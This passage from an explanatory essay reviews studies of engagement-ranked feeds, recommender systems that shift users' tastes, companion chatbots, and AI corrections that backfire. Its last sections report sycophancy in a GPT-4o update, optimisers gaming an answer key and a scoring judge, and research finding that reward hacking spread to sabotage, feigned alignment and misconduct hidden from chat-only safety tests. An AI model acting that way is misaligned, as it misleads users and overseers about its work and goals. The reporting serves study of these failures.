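With both features on, left-wing and right-wing users clicked on extreme items from their own side about 20% more often, and on centrist news about 15–20% less often. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly. But the gap between left and right did not widen for gender policies, and the rise in extreme clicks was not significant for climate change.

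This is good evidence that the loop can operate with real people. But the experiment turned both features on together, so only the simulations separate their effects. Participants also had to choose from a list of divisive political news, with no other kind of content available. D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest the effect might be stronger on real platforms, where people can comment as well as like and share, though nobody has tested this. They regard Facebook's 2018 change as a move in the same direction on both parameters, because it gave more weight to comments and shares and less to interactions with strangers.

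### Comparing the feeds of real users

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of ranking on Twitter, now called X. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. The users answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

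The table shows the difference between the engagement-based feed and the chronological one in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers varied within the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
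| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the anger ratings followed a normal distribution, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet in the engagement-based feed was angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological feed. Readers also felt angrier and slightly happier, so the ranking favoured emotional tweets generally. Their feelings about the other side are reactions to single tweets. Whether a feed changes political opinions is a separate question, and *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that it did on X.

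The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to the purpose of ranking. If Twitter's system was meant to spare users from tweets they didn't want, it did slightly better than the chronological feed overall, but it backfired for political tweets, where it did worse.

The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline because the ranking algorithm had already influenced it. People follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and writers may learn to produce whatever it promotes. Milli and colleagues point out that the long-term effect on content could therefore be larger than the difference they measured. Their participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

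X's feed also tends to promote posts that conflict with its users' values, according to *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). In September and October 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, security and caring for others. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in those posts, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical).

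People tended to follow accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the correlation between their values and those the ranking promoted was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. When the researchers repeated the study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts they replied to, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. Only 6.8% of users' actions were replies, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If each reply counted as 27 likes and every other action as one, replies would make up about two-thirds of the weighted total.

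This explanation is plausible but tentative. The engagement data cover 961 actions by 149 people, including only about 65 replies, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism still needs causal testing. Stanford HAI's article on the study overstates the result by saying that users engage more with content they disagree with, since likes and reposts showed the opposite. The weights may also have changed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the ranking code X released in January 2026 uses an architecture taken from the language model Grok-1.

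### A randomised experiment on Bluesky

Outside researchers can't change the ranking on X, but they can build their own feeds on Bluesky, a smaller network. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a Bluesky experiment that William Brady and colleagues published in Nature. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement to imitate the major platforms, one was chronological, and one was the researchers' own redesign.

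Moral outrage and political content increased most. The engagement-based feed contained about 37% more of them than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the same university, reports a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election. The exact size is therefore uncertain, but both accounts describe a substantial increase. Brady's team assigned the feeds at random, so differences in what users wanted can't explain the increase.

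Users with the engagement-based feed did not post, like or share significantly differently from the other users in the study, and hardly anyone interacted with the hostile posts. This fits D'Ignazi and colleagues' claim that a very active minority determines what everyone else sees. It does not support their claim that everyone else then engages with more of that content, although they counted clicks, while Brady's team looked at posts, likes and shares.

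The redesigned feed reduced the reach of the small number of extreme users whom engagement-based ranking usually promotes. Its users saw less outrage and less toxic content than those with the engagement-based feed, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more. Northwestern University lists lowering the probability of toxic posts among the design's aims, while Kellogg Insight presents the design as making no judgement about content. A drop in toxicity would be expected if the feed demoted toxic posts directly, so the drop is evidence that extreme users were the source of much of the problem only if the feed did nothing more than reduce their reach.

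Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers built the engagement-based feed to imitate a commercial one. The experiment therefore tests this type of ranking more directly than it tests any particular company's system.

Commercial systems also contain rules that reduce misinformation. A large experiment during the 2020 election campaign compared users' exposure to misinformation in Facebook's usual feed and in a chronological one. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* argues that Facebook made temporary emergency changes after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that these reduced the misinformation in the ranked feed. The comparison therefore partly measured the effect of the emergency changes.

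### Do users choose this content?

Defenders of engagement-ranked feeds can reply that these feeds give people what they want, and people do use them more than chronological ones. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) reports that when Meta, Facebook's parent company, gave some users chronological feeds for three months in 2020, the time they spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

The best-known argument that user demand explains exposure to extreme content concerns YouTube. Studies recounted by Milli and colleagues found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites. Those viewers had apparently sought out the content, or at least chosen to return to it. Before these studies, critics had often argued that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step towards political extremes. More broadly, *Misunderstanding the harms of online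 misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) lists the belief that algorithms are largely responsible for exposure to problematic content as one of three common misperceptions.

These findings are compatible with the Twitter and Bluesky results, because they concern where extreme content gets its audience rather than what ranking does to a typical feed. Suppose 900 people would each see one hostile post a day in a chronological feed, and 100 enthusiasts seek out 50 each. If ranking raises the number seen by each of the 900 to 1.8 a day, most people see 80% more hostile posts, but the enthusiasts still account for about three-quarters of all views of such posts.

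Subscriptions also depend partly on the algorithm, since a viewer may have discovered a channel through a recommendation months earlier. For this reason, the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay attributes such patterns to the interaction between users and algorithms rather than to either alone.

Milli and colleagues partly answer this objection by comparing the ranked feed with a chronological feed that contained only accounts people had chosen to follow. Those choices therefore can't explain why the ranked feed was angrier. Users might still have preferred the angrier tweets from those accounts, but when asked, they wanted the political ones less.

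People may say they want calm, balanced reporting and then click on something else. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to follow the first kind and enjoyed the content more, but they felt less well off afterwards and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults likewise distinguished posts that draw engagement from those an ideal feed would put first. More clicks are therefore weak evidence that a feed serves its users well, even by their own standards.

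However, asking users what they want removes only some of the hostility. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets they had collected for each person and picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and contained fewer hostile tweets. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

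This may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter's algorithm had selected. There may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing readers more from their own side.

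## Do feeds and companion chatbots change the people who use them?

The Twitter and Bluesky studies found that engagement-based ranking can fill a feed with angrier and more partisan posts. That doesn't show whether the feed changes the people who read it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that rewarding a system for clicks creates an incentive to change its users. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he predicts that such systems will learn both what people like and how to make them "more predictable in their clicking behaviour".

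In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) based this claim on theory and simulations. He added, as a matter of common sense, that people with more extreme views are probably easier to predict. If so, an algorithm with no political leaning could still polarise its users.

### How a recommender could profit from changing its users

Suppose a recommender shows a woman one video a day. Her tastes are broad and depend on her mood, so she clicks on only 30% of the videos, however well the system chooses. If it instead shows her only political videos, she clicks on 20% of them for the first 20 days. By then she has become a political enthusiast, and she clicks on 50% from then on.

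Over 100 days, catering to her existing tastes gets 30 clicks and changing them gets 44. Over 30 days, both approaches get 9, so the system gains from changing her tastes only if it counts clicks more than a month ahead. A myopic system picks each video for its chance of a click today, so it would never give up clicks now for more clicks later. But *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) says that companies increasingly optimise for long-term engagement, often with reinforcement learning, which can take later rewards into account.

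The example also assumes that videos can change the woman's tastes this much, and that the system can learn this from noisy click data. A recommender might gain far more from better predicting what she already likes than from changing her tastes.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between an incentive being present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise a system's score. It is revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and otherwise hidden. The system pursues the incentive only if it behaves that way. Russell's argument gives reason to think that an incentive to change users is present, but a company's choice of training method may keep it hidden.

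Krueger and colleagues showed that it can be hard to keep an incentive hidden. In one test, a program repeatedly chooses to "cooperate" or "defect". Cooperating loses half a point now but gains a full point in the next round. The researchers set the program to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect. Cooperating is a failure in this test because the program is giving up current reward for future reward.

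Programs trained in the ordinary way almost always passed. The researchers then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large groups, the programs often learned to cooperate, although the reward had not changed. Copies that happened to cooperate were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation by the time they were scored, so the selection favoured them. A company that tests several myopic feeds for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement selects in a similar way, and could favour a feed that changes its users.

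Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Reading about a topic made users more interested in it, and users who disliked the top article visited less often. Selecting among copies of the recommender made it more accurate sooner, but also made users' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The researchers had built these shifts into the simulation, so it shows only that selection increased them.

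The simulated site therefore changed its audience in two ways, by altering people's interests and by driving some people away. A real site's users could become more extreme on average because moderates had left, even if nobody had changed their mind. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to distinguish changes in people's views from changes in who uses the site.

### Comparing people with who they might have been

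In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender of political content. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with early recommendations so that they would click more reliably on later ones.

Carroll and colleagues, who included Russell, proposed a way to detect such effects before a company launches a new recommender:

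1. Train a model on records of what past users saw and chose, so that it can infer how their tastes changed.
2. Use the model to simulate how tastes would change under the new recommender.
3. Simulate the same users with a feed of randomly chosen items. This stands in for having no recommender, and the researchers call the resulting changes natural shifts.
4. Score the items that users chose under the new recommender in three ways: by the tastes they had when they chose them, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with the random feed.

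If a jazz lover comes to prefer wrestling videos, those videos suit their new tastes but not their old ones. Engagement measures only the fit with their new tastes, so it would be just as high if the recommender had completely replaced what the person wanted.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose choices were less random if they had certain tastes. The table shows total scores over ten rounds. The researchers trained the penalised systems to do well on all three scores, and the others to do well on engagement alone.

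| Recommender | By current tastes (engagement) | By original tastes | By random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system earned 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but what users chose scored slightly below zero when judged by their original tastes. If the aim was to help people find what they had wanted when they arrived, the system failed almost completely even as its main measure rose. The penalty largely fixed this, but it also reduced the long-term system's engagement by 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight.

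These scores used the simulated users' true tastes, which a company could never see. When the researchers estimated those tastes from behaviour alone, they gave the unpenalised long-term system a combined score of 8.91 instead of the true 6.33, but still ranked it well below the penalised version.

There are good reasons to be cautious about applying this to real people. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting where the system would benefit from changing users. A random feed is also an odd baseline, since people without a recommender would still hear about things from friends and television. People can also be glad that their tastes have changed, so a system that kept everyone's tastes fixed would be a poor one. In 2022, the researchers wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence of this kind occurs in practice.

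Tastes can also narrow when a recommender has no incentive to change them. In a model that Facebook presented in 2021, the recommender shows people more of what they seem to like, and their tastes move slightly towards what they see. Unlike the loan example, this loop has no stable point, so even a slight initial preference can produce an increasingly narrow feed.

Facebook also ran an experiment on a real video service, ranking videos with borderline nudity lower for users who consistently saw a lot of them. Overall engagement rose by 2%. The old ranking had apparently shown these users more of these videos than was good even for engagement, but the experiment did not establish that the ranking had changed their tastes.

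### Switching the algorithm off

Russell told the Senate on 25 July 2023 that companies' secrecy made it impossible to test his claim with large-scale experiments. Two days later, academics working with Meta published results from several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The experiments measured political attitudes instead of how predictable users were, so they tested only part of his argument.

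Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. This substantially changed what they saw, with more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But the new feed had no significant effect on affective polarisation, how far apart users were on political issues, or what they knew about politics.

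Nyhan, Settle and colleagues left Facebook's algorithm on but showed users less content from sources that shared their politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). Dartmouth's *Researchers Examine ‘Like-Minded Sources’ on Social Media* (2023) reports that the change had no measurable effect on political beliefs or attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshares or political advertisements also left polarisation unchanged.

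Other researchers have disputed some of the Meta results. Even if the results are valid, they are weaker evidence of harmlessness than they may appear. The chronological feed was better in some ways and worse in others, so its effects on attitudes could have cancelled out. The participants had also been using Meta's algorithms before the experiment. If the algorithms had already changed their views, and those changes lasted, three months of a chronological feed would have made little difference.

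### Switching it on

Gauthier and colleagues tested this possibility on X in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. About three-quarters of the 4,965 Americans in their main sample had been using the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, so they could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed, as well as the effect of switching it off for the others.

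The table gives the changes in percentage points, compared with people who kept the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
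| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. About three times as many people took part in the switching-off comparison, so a lack of data doesn't explain the difference. People moved to the right on particular questions, but affective polarisation (hostility to the other side) did not change significantly in either direction. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

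Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and political activists, and people who saw these posts began to follow conservative activists. Anyone who later switched the algorithm off would still follow those activists and see their posts.

The researchers checked this by comparing the chronological feeds, which depend only on whom a person follows, of the two groups that had started without the algorithm. After the experiment, the feeds of people who had used the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who hadn't. Using the algorithm had therefore changed what these people would see even if they switched it off.

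This could also explain why people's views don't change when the algorithmic ranking is turned off but sometimes do when they leave a platform. Gauthier and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which people who deactivated their Facebook accounts in 2018 became less politically polarised. People who deactivate their accounts stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow, as well as losing the ranking.

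The explanation is plausible but not proven. The experiment randomly assigned feeds, not followed accounts, so it can't establish how much of the change in views came from following activists. People who had chosen the chronological feed were, on average, older and better educated than those who hadn't. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but these users may have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much they wanted to control what they saw.

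The results support only part of Russell's argument. People given the algorithm used X more, and their views changed. But the experiment did not measure whether they became easier to predict, and it gives no sign that the algorithm promoted conservative posts to change anyone's views. The algorithm may have introduced people to accounts they would have liked anyway. The shift in opinion would also count as a backfire only if X had introduced the algorithm to prevent it.

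### Changing what the algorithm promotes

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of changing one kind of content, whereas comparing two existing feeds changes many things at once. The researchers built a tool that reordered people's feeds on X as they loaded, without the company's help. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, the tool used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes in the feeds of 1,256 users, and moved those posts up or down. Moving them down made people's feelings towards the opposing party warmer by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

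Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer and larger test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer and randomly assigned them to the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives. The experiment lasted six months, from before the 2024 election until after the inauguration.

One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another did the same but also demoted insults and moral outrage. Two replaced political posts, one with posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats and the other with posts that challenged stereotypes about the two groups. The last added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

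On average, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect that would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap in feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 points. According to Stray and colleagues, that gap has grown by an average of about 0.6 points a year in the United States over recent decades, so the change reversed about two and a half years of growth.

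Part of the reduction came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, which is a less appealing way to close the gap than feeling warmer towards the other. Only two of the five alternatives had a statistically significant effect on their own: one added news, and the other promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones. The estimated effects of the other three were in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

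The new feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Adding news did not make people better informed about it. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly when the feeds added news or challenged stereotypes. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, while time on X rose by about a third of a minute.

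Stray and colleagues expect the effects to be larger if a whole platform changed its ranking, because writers would adapt and users would influence one another. They also couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. These arguments are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them. Publishers and parties adapted to Facebook's 2018 ranking in ways the company had not intended.

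These two experiments show that what a feed promotes can affect hostility between parties. Because their baseline was the commercial feed, they cannot show whether commercial ranking had raised that hostility. The studies that compared ranked feeds with chronological ones, on Meta's platforms and on X, found no significant difference in affective polarisation.

### Companion chatbots and loneliness

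Companion chatbots simulate a friend or partner in conversation, and companies often present them as a remedy for loneliness. They therefore test for backfire more directly than social media feeds do, since few companies started ranking feeds to reduce political hostility. A companion chatbot has backfired if its users end up lonelier than they would have been without it.

Russell's argument applies here too. A company that earns money from time spent chatting may earn more from a user who stays lonely and keeps coming back than from one who makes friends and leaves. The company could therefore have an incentive to keep people lonely, but whether any chatbot acts on it is an empirical question.

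The short-term evidence is encouraging. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, the companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week. Feeling heard by the chatbot seemed to explain much of the benefit.

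A person could feel less lonely after each conversation with a chatbot and still grow lonelier over time. Suppose a man's loneliness starts at 50 on a 100-point scale, and each evening's chat lowers it by 5 points until the next morning. If he also sees his friends less and becomes one point lonelier each week, then after ten weeks he starts the evening at 60 and ends it at 55. Every chat has helped, but even right after one he is lonelier than before he had the chatbot. A week-long study would be too short to detect this.

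In a longer trial, Fang and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT asked about 980 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

The differences between the randomly assigned groups were modest. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot heavily.

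The most worrying result was that people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to spend less time with other people. But the amount of use was not randomised; participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may have chatted more.

Suppose 200 people in a group of 1,000 are lonely. Half of the lonely people become heavy users of a chatbot, compared with a tenth of everyone else. If the chatbot has no effect, 56% of heavy users will be lonely, compared with 12% of light users. Even if it ends loneliness for a fifth of the lonely heavy users, 44% of heavy users will still be lonely, so a chatbot that helps could appear to do harm. Researchers can reduce this problem by adjusting for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for later events, such as a breakup during the study, which may make someone lonelier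 and also lead them to chat more.

Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so comparing the randomly assigned groups can show which kinds of use are better or worse, but not whether people would have been less lonely without a chatbot. ChatGPT is also a general assistant, and people may respond differently to a product designed to act as a friend. To test whether companion chatbots make people lonelier, researchers would need to give them to some people and not to others for several months, and ask about loneliness at times when nobody had just finished a chat.

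## Can training or correcting an AI system produce more of the fault being corrected?

A developer who finds a fault in an AI system can retrain the system, rewrite its instructions or interrupt it when it seems to be going wrong. Any of these can make the fault worse. A baseline is often easier to establish here than for social media feeds or police patrols, because developers can keep a copy of the uncorrected system and give both versions the same tests.

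Much retraining uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its responses score higher on one or more reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The combined score is a proxy for good behaviour, and which behaviour it rewards depends on the weight of each signal.

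### A more flattering ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

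The new version of GPT-4o was noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company acknowledged having focused too much on short-term feedback.

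Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.7 points and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If user ratings make up a quarter of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.65 to 0.575. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 0.65 to 0.6. The order switches at 40%, so two changes that each moved a quarter of the weight to user ratings would pass when tested separately, but together they would make the flattering answer win.

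The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. The trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it partly measured the same thing as the new reward signal. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

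OpenAI said the update was more sycophantic than the previous version, but gave no figure for the increase. The company had added the ratings to catch bad answers in general, and nobody has shown that bad answers as a whole became more common, so the case is not quite a backfire. But OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, so the update undid some of the company's earlier work. The case also differs from the overoptimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured, because OpenAI had changed the reward as well as optimising it.

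### An accurate alarm that causes failures

Developers can also try to correct an AI agent while it works. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested this with a critic, a small language model trained to predict whether an agent would fail. When the predicted risk was above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

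Given one example from a run that failed and one from a run that succeeded, the critic would assign the higher risk to the failed run about 94% of the time. Yet it cut one agent's success rate on a set of factual questions from 64% to 38%.

An interruption can rescue a run that was going to fail, but it can also ruin one that was going to succeed. Whether the critic helps overall depends on three rates:

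- p, the failure rate, is the share of tasks that the agent fails without the critic.
- r, the recovery rate, is the share of those failures that become successes with the critic.
- d, the disruption rate, is the share of the original successes that become failures.

As a share of all tasks, the critic rescues pr and ruins (1 − p)d, so the success rate changes by pr − (1 − p)d. This is positive when pr is greater than d − pd. Adding pd to both sides gives p(r + d) > d, so the critic helps only if

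p > d/(r + d).

In one run of 100 questions, an agent built on the model Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 58 without the critic. With the critic, 7 of the 42 failures became successes and 11 of the 58 successes became failures. The recovery rate was therefore 16.7% and the disruption rate 19.0%, which puts the break-even failure rate at 19.0/(16.7 + 19.0), or 53%. The agent's failure rate was below that, at 42%, so adding the critic reduced successes from 58 to 54.

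The same agent did much worse at chores in a simulated household, failing 89% of the time in a pilot with 50 tasks. The critic rescued 12% of the failing runs (the recovery rate) and ruined 56% of the successful ones (the disruption rate), but very few runs were successful. Because the failure rate was above the break-even rate of 82%, the formula predicted a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version of the critic raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

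Vasudev and colleagues tried four versions, pairing each of the two kinds of interruption with either raw or adjusted risk estimates. The table gives the average success rates for three agents.

| Tasks | Agent's model | Without the critic | With the critic (range of four versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| Factual questions | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
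| Factual questions | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.0% |
| General assistant tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| General assistant tasks | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| General assistant tasks | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| Household chores | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| Household chores | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| Household chores | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

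A high failure rate isn't enough to make a critic worthwhile. The Qwen agent failed 81% of the assistant tasks, and every version of the critic seemed to make it do worse, although with only 30 tasks the drop could be due to chance. In a separate test, a model that had one attempt to fix each piece of software failed 90% of the time, but interrupting it did not help. Starting again gave it no new information, so it had little chance of recovering. As r approaches zero, the break-even failure rate approaches 100%.

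The critic's accuracy does not appear in the formula, but it affects r and d. A critic that never interrupted a run that would have succeeded could do no harm. The 94% figure measures how well the critic ranked runs by risk, not how often it raised false alarms. In the test of 100 questions, the critic interrupted 78 attempts at least three times each. Only 42 attempts in total would have failed without it, so at least 36 of those 78 would have succeeded. In another comparison, the Qwen agent succeeded 57% of the time when left alone, 51% when the critic interrupted it, and 49% when it was interrupted at random about as often.

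On the factual questions, all the disruptions came from interruptions during the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. One question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer immediately, but an interruption prompted it to search, the search triggered another interruption, and the agent used up its remaining steps without answering. For the MiniMax agent, the share of questions that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

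This is a full backfire, because the critic was meant to reduce failed tasks and the MiniMax agent failed more often with it. The agent's failure rate on factual questions was 36% without the critic and 62% with it, a rise far larger than chance would explain. Smaller differences are less certain, because the test could reliably detect only changes of about 5 percentage points or more, and an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next by chance.

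Vasudev and colleagues estimated that even a perfect critic, which interrupted only the runs that were going to fail, would have raised success on the factual questions by just 4 to 8 points. They recommend first trying a critic on 50 to 100 tasks to estimate the three rates. If the agent rarely succeeds, though, a pilot of this size will contain few successes, so its estimate of the disruption rate will be rough.

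### A wrong label and a missing tax rule

Instead of interrupting an agent, a developer can have another AI model rewrite its instructions after each round of mistakes. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running such loops on commercial contracts, legal compliance and code reviews. In one compliance case, the loop removed instructions that were correct:

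1. Human reviewers had marked clauses in contracts as acceptable or as violations. A program turned their decisions into an answer key, but it marked a clause as acceptable whenever a particular piece of text was missing from the record, even if the reviewer had described a violation.
2. One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required. The answer key listed it as compliant.
3. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses. An AI judge compared this with the answer key and counted it as an error.
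4. The optimiser treated the correct report as the fault to fix, and removed the tax-compliance rules from the agent's instructions.
5. The agent then agreed with the answer key, and its score went up.

The wrong label would have lost the agent one point in a one-off test, but in the loop it changed how the agent would treat every later contract. Suppose there are 20 test cases, and 50 of the next 1,000 contracts lack required tax clauses. Removing the rules raises the test score by 5 percentage points, but the agent could then miss all 50. Checking the new instructions on a separate set of cases would not reveal the problem if the same faulty program had labelled those cases too.

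In an early prototype of another loop, the optimiser was supposed to bring an AI judge's ratings of code closer to those of human experts. It replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing usable ratings, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. Because the judge had previously given too many 4s and 5s, this reduced its average error from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the loop selected the new version as the best. But the ratings no longer distinguished good code from bad, which a person noticed when checking the results.

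In the tax case, the agent became worse at spotting missing tax clauses than it had been under its original instructions, so the loop backfired for that type of error. Wahi doesn't report how many violations the agent then missed, or whether its errors increased overall. Other edits may have made it better at spotting other violations. The account is also one author's field report on internal systems that outsiders can't test.

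### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

The tax-rule optimiser followed an error that somebody had put in the answer key, but models can also find weaknesses in their tests themselves. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward without doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) studied this with puzzles where they could check whether the tests passed and whether the answer was mathematically correct. If just 1% of the examples in a model's earlier training showed cheating, the behaviour resurfaced during reinforcement learning, which amplified it and spread it to other kinds of task.

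Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and feign agreement with their developers' aims. The coding training was not meant to reduce these behaviours, so they were a side effect, but Anthropic then tried to remove them.

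According to the summary of the results in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), ordinary safety training on chat-like conversations eliminated the misconduct in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the models worked as agents. The safety training therefore did not increase the fault, but it made what remained harder to see, because a developer who tested the model only in conversation would have concluded that the problem was gone.

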